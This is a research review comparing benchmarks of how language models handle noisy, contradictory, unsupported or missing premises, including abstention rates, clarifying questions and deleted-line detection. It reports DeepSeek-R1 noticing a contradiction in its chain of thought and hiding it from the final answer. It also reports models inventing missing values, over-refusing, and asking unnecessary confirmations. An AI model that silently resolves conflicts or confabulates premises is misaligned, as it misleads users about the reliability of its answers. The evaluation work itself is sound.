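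The 24 models lost 20.8% of their score on average. Failed tool calls were the most harmful noise from tools, and contradictory instructions were the most harmful from users. Irrelevant material was not the main cause of the loss, and redundant tool output was among the milder problems. Noise in the middle of a task usually did more harm than noise near the beginning or the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent is cautious at the start, commits to a course in the middle based on what it has gathered, and has few choices left at the end.

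### Whether longer reasoning helps

Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are mostly less robust than other models. In the transcripts they read, reasoning models often mistook the noise for a meaningful signal and built an elaborate explanation around it. But their two groups contain different models. Comparing a model with its own reasoning version is fairer, and their results allow this for eight models, each under five noisy conditions. The reasoning version lost a smaller share of its score in 24 of the 40 comparisons and a larger share in 15, with one tie. Many of the differences are tiny. With tool noise in the customer-service tasks, the reasoning version was more robust in six of the eight pairs.

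A model can also lose more to noise than another and still be the better choice. Noisy tools cut Qwen3-Max's success rate on those tasks from 57% to 34% without reasoning and from 87% to 56% with it. The reasoning version lost 31 points instead of 23, but its success rate with noise was almost as high as the other version's without noise.

*Lost in the Noise* sorts questions by how closely the distractor resembles the question. The greater the resemblance, the longer the models reasoned and the less often they were right. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra tokens didn't come simply from having more to read. The paper describes the link between longer reasoning and lower accuracy as inverse scaling, meaning that more computation makes the results worse. A simpler explanation is that a similar distractor makes the problem harder, and models write more about hard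 problems. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to give the same model the same distractors with different limits on its reasoning.

In *GSM-Noise*, o3-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly unaffected by irrelevant statements and the other noise around them. Together, these results suggest that reasoning usually raises a model's score on noisy input but does not reliably prevent distraction. None of them shows that cutting a model's reasoning short would help it ignore a distractor.

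### Statements that contradict the problem

*Lost in the Noise* scores only whether the model still gets the right answer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* measures whether it also reports a false statement, using its Premise Critique Bench, which contains four kinds of error:

- **A contradictory premise.** Of 50 books in a library, half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish. Another sentence says that 20% are in German. There are 20 Spanish books or 15, depending on which figure is right.
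- **A contradictory inference.** Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn, a skein is 364 yards long, and Mariah uses 182 yards. A quarter of 364 is 91, so the conflict appears only after a calculation.
- **A flawed partial solution.** The model has to continue a solution that already contains a mistake.
- **A flawed solution with a different question.** A worked solution contains a mistake, and the prompt then asks something related that doesn't concern it.

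The researchers had GPT-4.1 plant 100 errors of each kind at each of three levels of difficulty, for a total of 1,200 problems. Each problem has a correct version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors. The model o3-mini judged whether each response identified the flaw. The table shows how often eight of the fifteen models did so, as a percentage.

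| Model | Not told to check | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2 | 77.9 |
| o3-mini | 14.4 | 73.2 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 |

All of these models are from early 2025 or before, so the rates themselves are out of date, and the gap between the columns is more interesting. o4-mini reported only 4% of the errors unprompted but found about three quarters when told to look, so the low rate wasn't due to an inability to find them. Without being told to look, models reported contradictory premises most often and flawed partial solutions least often. Harder mathematics also lowered the rates.

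Three Qwen3 models were tested both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the unprompted rate by 6 to 11 percentage points, from 24.7% to 35.3% in the largest model, but it made almost no difference when the prompt told the models to check.

Some models notice an error in the problem but don't mention it in their answer. In the yarn problem, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought repeatedly returns to the conflict between the quarter and the 182 yards. It considers a misprint, then decides to drop the quarter and use the 182 yards. The final answer, 364 yards for Mariah and her grandmother together, doesn't mention any of this, so the user would have no reason to suspect a problem. If the quarter was right, the total should have been 273 yards.

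This silent deliberation also uses more tokens. On the easiest set, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 956 tokens for correct problems and 2,590 for flawed ones. When instructed to check, it averaged only 1,014, perhaps because it could report the conflict instead of trying to explain it away.

The benchmark never gives models a correct problem together with the instruction to check it, and none of its four measures counts false alarms. The judge requires a model to identify the actual flaw, so a vague complaint shouldn't earn credit. But a model that finds 74% of real errors when told to check could also be inventing errors in sound problems. Running the 1,200 existing correct versions with the instruction would show how often this happens.

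The scoring rule for the fourth kind of error is also debatable. If the new question doesn't depend on the faulty solution, a model can answer it correctly and still fail for not pointing out the mistake. Pointing it out would be helpful, but failing to do so is much less serious than giving the wrong amount of yarn.

### Facts that appear only in the question

A statement can lack support without contradicting anything. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) calls a premise unsupported if it appears only in the question and not in the problem or passage that the question is about. In one example, Jones has 14 things to sell, and the problem doesn't give their price. The question asks for the total in dollars. One version of the question begins by stating that Jones was born in Ohio, and the other begins by stating that he sells each one for $3.

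The problem supports neither the statement about the birthplace nor the one about the price, but the model can use the price in a calculation. It answered $42 without comment when given the price. When given the birthplace, it replied that there was no financial information and that no one could determine the total.

Madiraju built such questions from GSM8K problems. The premise was either usable, like the price, or inert, like the birthplace, and it concerned either a person in the problem or someone outside it. Each of the four combinations had 150 items. Madiraju tested two Gemma 4 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with about 2 to 26 billion parameters. A response counted as flagged if it said the question couldn't be answered from the given information, and as committed if it gave an answer anyway. The figures are percentages.

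| Model | Premise about | Flagged, inert | Flagged, usable | Committed, inert | Committed, usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Person in problem | 85.3 | 55.3 | 36.7 | 54.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Stranger | 86.7 | 64.0 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Person in problem | 67.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Stranger | 69.3 | 55.3 | 28.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Person in problem | 88.7 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 40.0 |
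| Qwen2.5 7B | Stranger | 90.7 | 79.3 | 18.7 | 28.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Person in problem | 90.7 | 78.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Stranger | 92.0 | 84.0 | 23.3 | 38.7 |

When a premise was usable rather than inert, the models flagged it 8 to 30 percentage points less often and committed to an answer 9 to 37 points more often. All 16 differences remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family, but size may not be the only reason, because the 26B model also ran in a compressed 4-bit form on different software.

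A program scored the responses by searching for phrases such as "cannot be determined". Madiraju read 40 responses by hand and found that the rule for detecting commitment missed some answers. Rescoring all the responses showed that the rule had missed 21.3% of the usable items but only 4.0% of the inert ones, which had made the effect look smaller than it was. The table uses the corrected rule. Madiraju treats the audit as a sanity check rather than a validation, which is fair because 40 responses across 16 combinations of model and condition average fewer than three each.

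### When accepting the premise is reasonable

A person who asks for the total "given that" each item costs $3 may want the model to assume that price, as Madiraju acknowledges. None of the prompts in the main experiment told the models to reject facts that appeared only in the question, so answering $42 can be legitimate conditional reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that giving models information they can calculate with makes them less likely to check its source. It doesn't show that they fail to check when asked to.

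The formal definition of a well-posed problem strengthens the objection. If the set of premises includes everything in the prompt, then F contains only $42 when the prompt gives the price, and nothing when it gives the birthplace. A model is then right to answer the first question and flag the second. On that reading, the models flagged the usable version surprisingly often. Gemma 4 26B did so for at least 78% of the items, which would be over-refusal.

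Gemma 4 26B flagged 78.7% of the usable premises about a person in the problem and committed to an answer on 48.7%. These add up to 127%, so it must have done both on at least 27%. If those responses said something like "the problem gives no price, but at $3 each the total is $42", they may be the best of all, yet they count against the model in the commitment rate. Separating them from answers with no warning would make the results much easier to interpret.

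Madiraju proposes a source-grounding condition to test whether the models can't check for support or just don't do it by default. The prompt would explicitly tell the model to rely only on facts in the problem or passage, and both kinds of premise would be run again. If the models then flagged usable and inert premises equally often, the original gap would reflect how they had understood the request. If they still accepted the $3, they would be failing a check the prompt asked for. Madiraju also recommends testing premises that the source directly contradicts, such as a price of $3 when the problem says $5.

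The distinction matters in practice because a model should accept a hypothetical from a user but not from a search result or another program. If a system should answer only from a particular document, the test prompt needs to include that instruction.

On questions based on SQuAD passages, models sometimes wrote that the invented figure was stated in the passage, which is hard to explain as conditional reasoning. Madiraju doesn't report how often this happened.

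### Wrong values, missing steps and model judges

Madiraju also compared asserting a missing fact with asking about it. On GSM8K problems, Gemma 4 E2B flagged the gap 86.7% of the time when the question asked for the fact and 48.7% when the question asserted it. The two smaller Qwen models also flagged assertions less often. On SQuAD passages, Gemma's rate fell from 94.7% to 52.7%, but both Qwen models flagged the gap at least 94% of the time with either form, so the evidence that the effect holds across both kinds of material comes from one model.

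Another experiment is less open to the objection about hypotheticals. Madiraju took chains of thought and either deleted an intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one. A model can detect the wrong value by checking it against the problem. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Gemma 4 E2B, the only model tested, still reached the correct answer.

| Position in the chain | Value deleted | Value wrong |
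|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6 | 18.6 |
| Middle | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Late | 97.9 | 34.5 |

The model flagged the wrong values only 34% of the time, but it did much better when it had to work the value out again. The low rate fits Aravindan and Kejriwal's finding that faulty beginnings misled small models far more than large ones, so it would be risky to assume that larger models would behave the same way.

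Madiraju then gave the four models worked solutions and asked them to judge whether each answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each model rejected.

| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.3 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
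| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.0 | 4.7 | 29.3 |

The largest model judged gaps more leniently than invented facts, the opposite of what Madiraju had expected. The three smaller models showed no difference. Qwen2.5 3B replied "VALID" to 148 of 150 items in one condition, so its results are weak evidence of how it judges either fault.

The judges accepted 78 to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. These may not be mistakes, because the question was whether the answer followed, and a reader can often fill in a missing step. A proper test would ask explicitly whether every step is present. Madiraju also suggests including solutions with plain arithmetic errors, to identify judges that accept nearly everything. Until someone runs these tests, testers who use a model to grade chains of thought shouldn't rely on it to detect missing steps.

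Madiraju had Gemma 4 E2B label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding, to encourage it to check its input. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This test used one prompt on one small model, and the larger models in the Premise Critique Bench found far more errors when told to look for them.

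## Testing with missing premises

In Madiraju's main experiment, the question asserted the fact missing from the problem. If a prompt leaves the fact out altogether, the model has to point out the gap, give an answer that depends on the missing value, or make a value up. Fan and colleagues gave twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 four sets of such problems, and measured how often each model abstained and how much it wrote. The table shows abstention rates in per cent for nine of the models on three of the sets. The last five rows are reasoning models.

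| Model | Undefined symbols | Question from another story | GSM8K, number removed | Tokens, number removed | Tokens, clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 96.3 | 46.9 | 202 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 20.0 | 99.0 | 54.5 | 103 | 156 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 85.7 | 92.0 | 53.8 | 131 | 148 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.0 | 98.3 | 44.0 | 219 | 246 |
| o1 | 78.0 | 99.0 | 55.7 | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 76.0 | 93.0 | 23.7 | 1,516 | 384 |
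| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0 | 88.3 | 24.6 | 2,302 | 519 |
| s1.1 32B | 18.0 | 57.0 | 16.0 | 5,024 | 1,896 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 84.3 | 16.5 | 3,246 | 1,226 |

Most models did well when the question came from a different story, where the mismatch is obvious. Scores on undefined symbols varied much more, partly because the grading model counted a formula as an answer on that set. When a GSM8K problem lacked one number, even o1, which abstained most often, answered 44% of the time.

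Models abstained even less often on the competition problems. GPT-4o abstained on 15.4% of them, o1 on 30.8% and Gemma 2 on 38.5%, though Gemma 2 also declined to answer 11.5% of the same problems with no premise missing. Fan and colleagues list 58 competition problems, but the percentages fit a total of 52 (with 8, 16 and 20 abstentions), so one problem changes a score by about two percentage points.

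DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.6 times as much when a number was missing, while GPT-4o wrote about 200 tokens either way. Much of the extra text was speculation. An average DeepSeek-R1 response contained "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" 45 times on an incomplete problem and 4 times on a clean twin. (The clean length for s1.1 may be a copying error, because the paper gives another model, QwQ-32B, exactly the same clean lengths on both GSM8K and the competition problems.)

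One problem was to find the value of ((γ)) + Ξ. The model s1.1 considered the number of letters in "gamma" and the letters' positions in the Greek alphabet, then settled on 63, because gamma and xi stand for 3 and 60 in Greek numerals. In another problem, Kyle buys last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the task is to find its original price. GPT-4o replied that it needed the discount. DeepSeek-R1 noted several times that the problem gave no discount, raised the possibility that 25% was standard, and eventually based an answer on an assumption. The complete GSM8K problem gives a discount of 25%, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been partly recalling it.

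The grading model, GPT-4o, read only the last two paragraphs of each response. If a model warned at the start that the discount was missing and ended with a price, its response counted as an ordinary answer. Some of the low abstention rates may therefore exclude responses that mentioned the gap, especially long ones, which have more room for an early warning.

### Whether reasoning models do worse

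Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking, and that models without reasoning training handle missing premises much better. Most of the GSM8K results fit this conclusion. The five models without reasoning training abstained on 44 to 55% of the incomplete problems. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini abstained on 40%, and four others on 16 to 25%.

The exception is o1, which abstained more often than GPT-4o on all four sets. It also wrote more than twice as much on incomplete GSM8K problems as on the complete versions, so a long response doesn't prevent a model from abstaining at the end. Training a model to reason at length evidently doesn't have to make it worse at abstaining than an ordinary model from the same company. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to show why o1 did better.

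Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was trained from is fairer than comparing models from different developers, which can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Both s1.1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from Qwen2.5 32B and were trained to imitate the long responses of other reasoning models. On GSM8K problems with a number removed, the original model abstained 44.0% of the time, R1-Distill 24.6% and s1.1 16.0%. On the competition problems, s1.1 and the original model both abstained 15.4% of the time.

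Kirichenko and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale with AbstentionBench, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Many are unanswerable for reasons other than missing premises, for example because they concern matters of opinion or facts that nobody knows. Others are mathematics and science test problems from which the researchers deleted everything before the final question. Treated this way, the sprint problem would read only "How many metres does he run a week?"

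AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from: s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less on the mathematics and science questions. s1.1 answered more of the answerable problems correctly than Qwen2.5 32B did, so poor training doesn't explain the drop in abstention.

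AbstentionBench also suggests that the o1 exception is limited. There, o1 beat GPT-4o on some sets of questions with false premises, but not in general. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average scores. Size made almost no difference among the Llama 3.1 models, which had 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Another comparison used Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell in the last stage, which was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On questions with missing context, however, it fell most sharply in an earlier stage, when the model learned from example responses, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of the decline.

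Deleting the context sometimes leaves a gap that a reader wouldn't object to. Gu and colleagues discuss a question about a circle and three points, which asks for the probability that every pair of points is less than the circle's radius apart. The question leaves out how the points are chosen and whether distance is measured along a straight line or an arc. Most mathematicians would assume that the points are chosen at random on the circle and that distance is measured in a straight line. A reply that states those assumptions and solves the problem seems at least as good as a refusal. A low abstention rate is therefore less worrying when a test has many items like this.

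### Giving the model more time

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason by interrupting its chain of thought after between 512 and 4,096 tokens and making it give a final answer. With more tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems. Abstention didn't improve on the GSM8K questions without context, and it fell on a set of unanswerable word problems. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same pattern. The results for o1 were mixed when the researchers changed its reasoning-effort setting, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what that setting does.

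The interruptions could have distorted these results by forcing an answer from a model that was about to abstain. In Fan and colleagues' tests, s1.1 averaged more than 5,000 tokens on GSM8K problems with a missing number, so even the largest allowance would have cut many responses short. But the smallest allowances didn't produce the least abstention, as they should have if interruption were the main reason it was low.

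In these two open models, extra reasoning helped with the arithmetic but not with declining to answer. The experiment doesn't show that cutting reasoning short is a good remedy, because a model that stops after 512 tokens also gets more of the answerable problems wrong.

### Whether models ask for the missing fact

*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models would ask for missing information. In one example from the paper, someone says that their living room is 6 metres long and asks how many 60-centimetre tiles they need, but doesn't give the width. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to split problems from two mathematics collections, MATH 500 and Omni-MATH, into a goal, premises and background. A program then removed one premise, and DeepSeek-R1 rewrote what was left as an ordinary problem. This produced 823 incomplete problems.

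The researchers gave five models either the problem alone or the problem with an instruction that they could ask for information if they needed it. The table shows the percentage of incomplete problems on which each model asked a question.

| Model | MATH 500, problem alone | MATH 500, told it may ask | Omni-MATH, problem alone | Omni-MATH, told it may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.1 | 48.7 | 18.7 | 44.0 |
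| Qwen3-Plus | 21.6 | 51.6 | 27.7 | 46.7 |
| o3-mini | 27.4 | 50.7 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 34.2 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 53.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.7 | 53.4 | 23.5 | 50.3 |

The models asked questions roughly a quarter of the time when given only the problem, and roughly half the time when told they could ask. Permission to ask led to few unnecessary questions. On complete problems, the models asked questions at most 2.5% of the time in MATH 500 and 8.3% in Omni-MATH.

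These figures are lower than the share of good responses, because they count only responses that ask a question. One incomplete problem reads "A bicycle is traveling. What is the bicycle's speed expressed in inches per second?" A model could reply that the speed isn't given, and that v feet per minute would be 0.2v inches per second. This reply is correct and useful, but it would count as a failure to ask.

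The five models come from five companies, yet all fell between 44 and 56% once they had permission. They may share a weakness. Some of the problems may also still be solvable, or have a conventional reading so obvious that a question seems pointless. DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each problem was incomplete, and people checked only a sample. If all five models answered the same problems without asking, those problems would be worth inspecting by hand.

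Huang and colleagues argue that asking for missing information saves effort. When DeepSeek-R1 was told it could ask and did so on a MATH 500 problem, its chain of thought was 0.6 times as long as when it answered a complete problem. When it was told it could ask but didn't, the chain was 2.1 times as long. Without that instruction, the saving disappeared, and its chains were 2.4 times as long as for a complete problem when it asked and 2.2 times when it didn't. The saving also disappeared for Qwen3-Plus, which reasoned for longer before asking than before answering. Perhaps these models ask only as a last resort when they haven't been told they can.

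Another 488 problems kept their premises but had their question removed, such as one that gives only a bicycle's speed, 20 feet per minute. When given only the problem, the models asked what the user wanted to know 3 to 21% of the time, except for Qwen3-Plus, which asked on 35% of the MATH 500 problems. When told they could ask, the models did so 35 to 58% of the time. For the two models whose chains of thought the researchers could read, the model made up a question and answered it in more than 90% of the failures.

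### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

DeepSeek-R1's response about Kyle's book mentions the missing discount several times before giving an answer. To see how common this is, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o look for doubt in each step of responses from four open reasoning models. On GSM8K problems with a number removed, 83 to 100% of responses expressed doubt, which first appeared within the first four steps on average. Yet DeepSeek-R1, for example, abstained on only 16.5% of these problems.

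The detection rates are probably too high. A response counted as a detection if GPT-4o found doubt in any one step, and DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 54 steps. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 2% of steps as expressing doubt, it would flag about two thirds of responses that long. The first doubts appear earlier than random errors usually would, so most may be real. But reasoning models also express self-doubt on sound problems, and Fan and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o found doubt in responses to the complete versions of these problems.

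In a stricter test, Huang and colleagues examined the missing-premise problems on which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus had failed to ask for more information. In 19 to 28% of these cases, depending on the model and the prompt, the model had recognised in its chain of thought that it needed to ask. In one chain of thought, the model reasons that it might give a wrong answer if it doesn't ask, concludes that it should request more details, and drafts the question. It then assumes that an equation has equal roots and answers the problem.

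Their figures allow a rough estimate of how often recognition led to a question. With the problem alone, DeepSeek-R1 asked on about 20 of every 100 incomplete problems and recognised the need on another 19 or so without asking. It therefore acted on about half of the gaps it recognised. When it had permission to ask, it asked on 46 and recognised the need on another 11, which is about 80%. Qwen3-Plus shows nearly the same change. If these estimates are right, permission helped the models notice more gaps as well as act on them. (The estimates assume that a model recognised the need whenever it asked. They may also miss some late recognition, because for long chains the researchers checked only the first ten steps.)

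Gu and colleagues measured the two stages directly, using problems from Fan and colleagues' sets and four parts of AbstentionBench, including medical questions. They first report that models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of incomplete problems. They describe these as frontier models, but the lowest figure is for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, abstained on 21.1%.

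They then trained those two models with what they call plain reinforcement learning. The name is a little misleading, because ordinary training for reasoning rewards correct answers, while theirs also rewarded the model for abstaining on incomplete problems and penalised it for abstaining on complete ones. The table divides every 100 incomplete problems into three groups, before and after this training. Every abstention is counted as a case where the model noted the gap, an assumption that Gu and colleagues' audit of 200 abstentions supports.

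| Model | Gap not noted | Noted, but answered | Abstained | Abstention given detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, before | 54.7 | 26.7 | 18.6 | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, after | 35.3 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B, before | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 | 40% |
| Qwen3-30B, after | 30.6 | 5.8 | 63.6 | 92% |

Before the training, the models didn't note about half of the gaps, and they answered anyway on about three in five of those they did note. Their detection rates of 45 and 53% are far below the 83 to 100% that Fan and colleagues found. The studies used different problems and models, but the method probably matters too, since Gu and colleagues had their judge assess each response as a whole.

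Qwen3-30B improved mostly because, after training, it acted on a larger share of the gaps it detected. If it had detected as many gaps as it did after training but still acted on only 40% of them, it would have abstained on 28% of the problems. If it had detected only as many as before training but acted on 92% of them, it would have abstained on 49%.

The last row of the table is uncertain because the paper reports two detection rates for Qwen3-30B after training, 69.4% in its results tables and 77.8% in an earlier passage. The abstention rate is 63.6% in both places. With the higher detection rate, the model noted the missing premise but answered anyway on 14 of every 100 problems instead of 6, and abstention given detection was 82%. In the earlier passage, the paper argues that a clear gap between detection and abstention remains after training. By the figures in the results tables, that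 gap had nearly closed for this model, and its main remaining weakness was failing to notice missing premises.

### Asking directly whether the premises suffice

In all of these tests, the model has to solve a problem. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, asked whether a set of statements was enough to prove a conclusion. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a formal notation for relations between categories, and its statements are called axioms. For example, if every graduate is a student and every student enrols in some course, then every graduate enrols in some course. Without the second axiom, the conclusion does not follow.

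The researchers took conclusions with long proofs from Snomed CT, a medical ontology with more than 350,000 axioms. For each conclusion, they found the smallest set of axioms that proves it and added axioms that play no part in any proof of it. To make an incomplete version, they removed one to four of the necessary axioms. The conclusion then can't follow from what remains, so the right verdict is certain. They wrote everything in English instead of symbols and used equal numbers of complete and incomplete sets.

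OpenAI's o4-mini reached an F1 score of about 0.93, regardless of how many axioms were missing. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1. The result is well above the 0.67 that a program would score by calling every set complete. Yang and colleagues refer to "models" when they discuss this result, but o4-mini was the only model they tested on the task.

The model may have had to avoid using its own knowledge to do this. Snomed CT contains real medical terms, and someone who knows that a disease belongs to a category can fill in the missing axiom from memory. But many of the proofs are simple chains in which each category belongs to the next, and a broken chain may be easier to spot than a missing quantity in a word problem.

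A score of 0.93 seems inconsistent with models answering most incomplete problems. The wording of the request probably explains much of the difference. Asking for James's weekly distance implies that the problem has an answer, while asking whether the premises suffice presents both yes and no as possible answers. The OWL result alone can't prove this, because the model, the material and the share of incomplete items all differ from the other tests.

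Experiments that changed only the prompt are better evidence of whether models can recognise missing or faulty information. In the Premise Critique Bench, o4-mini reported hardly any errors unprompted but most of them when told to check. In Huang and colleagues' test, models asked roughly twice as many questions when told they could ask. Gu and colleagues told models to verify that they had all the necessary information before solving anything. Without any training, this raised Qwen3-30B's abstention rate from 21.1% to 65.8%, slightly above the rate after reinforcement learning. Low abstention on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise a gap.

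Still, none of those prompts brought the models close to perfect performance, and some gaps are hard to find even when models check for them. GPT-4o gave a price for most of Ouyang's longest unanswerable restaurant problems, despite having the option to reply "unknown".

A correct verdict also doesn't show that the model understands what is missing. Yang and colleagues gave o4-mini the incomplete sets again and asked it to pick the axioms that belonged to the proof. The overlap between its choices and the correct set fell by up to 38% as more axioms went missing. This task is harder, since an axiom from the middle of a chain can look irrelevant once its neighbours are missing. But a user who is told only that the information is insufficient still has to work out what to add.

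To separate what a model can do from what it does by default, a tester can give it an incomplete and a complete version of every problem. Each version is used in two separate conversations, one asking for the answer and the other asking whether the text determines exactly one answer. Suppose that, of 100 incomplete problems, a model calls 85 insufficient when asked directly but abstains on only 30 when asked to solve them, all of them among the 85. It can recognise the gap in the other 55 but doesn't do so by default, or doesn't act on it. A better prompt might fix that, but the 15 it misses even when asked directly need better reasoning.

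A test that asks models directly whether a problem gives enough information must also include the complete version of each problem, because the question may lead some models to call every problem insufficient. Asking directly also works on models whose developers hide the chain of thought. Huang and colleagues could read the chain of thought for only two of their five models, and nobody outside the developers' companies can measure detection in the other three by reading it.

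### Missing images and newer models

A needed fact may be in a missing attachment. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers asked GPT-5.1 questions about images without providing the images or mentioning that they were missing. The model scored higher than when the researchers told it to guess. A model that answers a question about an absent X-ray is inventing a premise, as it does when it makes up the length of a sprint. In this experiment, though, many of the invented premises led to correct answers, because the wording of a question can reveal what the image would have shown.

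The result also affects ordinary image tests, because if a model can score well without the images, a high score doesn't prove that it used them. The researchers accept that models can process images, but argue that existing tests can't show when they do, and that a model that relies on the image for everyday photographs may not do so for X-rays. Running a test again without the images would show how much of the score depends on them. In that second run, the model should respond to every question by pointing out that the image is missing.

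Developers of newer models also have to watch for the opposite mistake, which is asking the user unnecessary questions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a document about the model's safety tests, lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours that OpenAI measures. Training a model to ask about every possible gap could easily increase that behaviour.

The models named in the tests of missing premises all date from 2025 or earlier, most from before the middle of that year, so their abstention rates are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still scored only 20 out of 100 on Tong and colleagues' five-category scale. In the beam-and-disk test, Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, rejected about twice as many flawed problems when the prompt stated the relevant limit, which suggests that the prompt still matters.

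## Testing whether omitted information is found and correctly restored

A model that answers 540 when the sprint problem gives no sprint length may have worked out the length from a session total, followed an instruction about how to fill blanks, or made the length up. Only the last is confabulation, but all three produce the same answer. A tester must therefore separately check whether a model notices an omission, whether it can derive the omitted fact when the rest of the input determines it, and whether it applies a stated default when the input does not.

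### Finding deleted lines

Noticing an omission is easiest to test when the model also has the complete text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and records of code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. A short program that compares two files could find every missing line. The table shows F1 scores in per cent, which fall if a model misses a deleted line or lists one that is still there.

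| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| o3-mini | 60.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
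| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.6 | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |

Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7. It also used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the whole prompt, which averaged 5,000. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the document in their chain of thought to find where the two versions differed, a method that works only if the model has the original.

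Fu and colleagues also tried inserting lines instead of deleting them, and concluded that omissions are harder to find than insertions. In poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5% at finding inserted lines, but 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% respectively at finding deleted ones. On code changes, they scored 86 to 97% for insertions and 29 to 36% for deletions.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt included a hint to expect lines about Harry Potter characters. A model can spot such a line in a poem without comparing the two versions. A fairer test would insert lines from other poems by the same author, with no hint about their subject.

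In another experiment, up to half of the lines were missing, and models tended to do worse when fewer were gone, at least on poems and numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can copy out a block of neighbouring deleted lines at once, whereas scattered deletions keep interrupting it. The scoring may also contribute. If a model finds every deleted line in a 100-line poem but wrongly lists five others, its F1 score is 95% when 50 lines are missing (precision 50/55) but 67% when only five are missing (precision 5/10). Separate figures for precision and recall would show how much of the effect comes from the scoring.

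### Whether attention explains the misses

Fu and colleagues suggest that models find inserted lines more easily than deleted ones because a model can attend to an inserted line, whereas a deleted line leaves nothing in the shortened copy to attend to.

To test this, they marked each deletion with a "missing line" marker. Claude's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of ten underscores also helped, but less.

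These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because markers would make the task easier for people too. The markers show how many lines are missing and where, so the model only has to find the neighbouring lines in the original and copy what lies between them. Even without markers, the shortened copy has a token at each gap, since every line ends in a line break. The trouble may be that nothing distinguishes that line break from the others.

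The explanation is also incomplete. With every gap marked, GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 50% on poems, while Claude scored 91% on number lists without markers or extended reasoning. Fu and colleagues didn't measure attention. Comparing attention at real gaps and at ordinary line breaks would test the explanation more directly.

### Omissions in clinical notes

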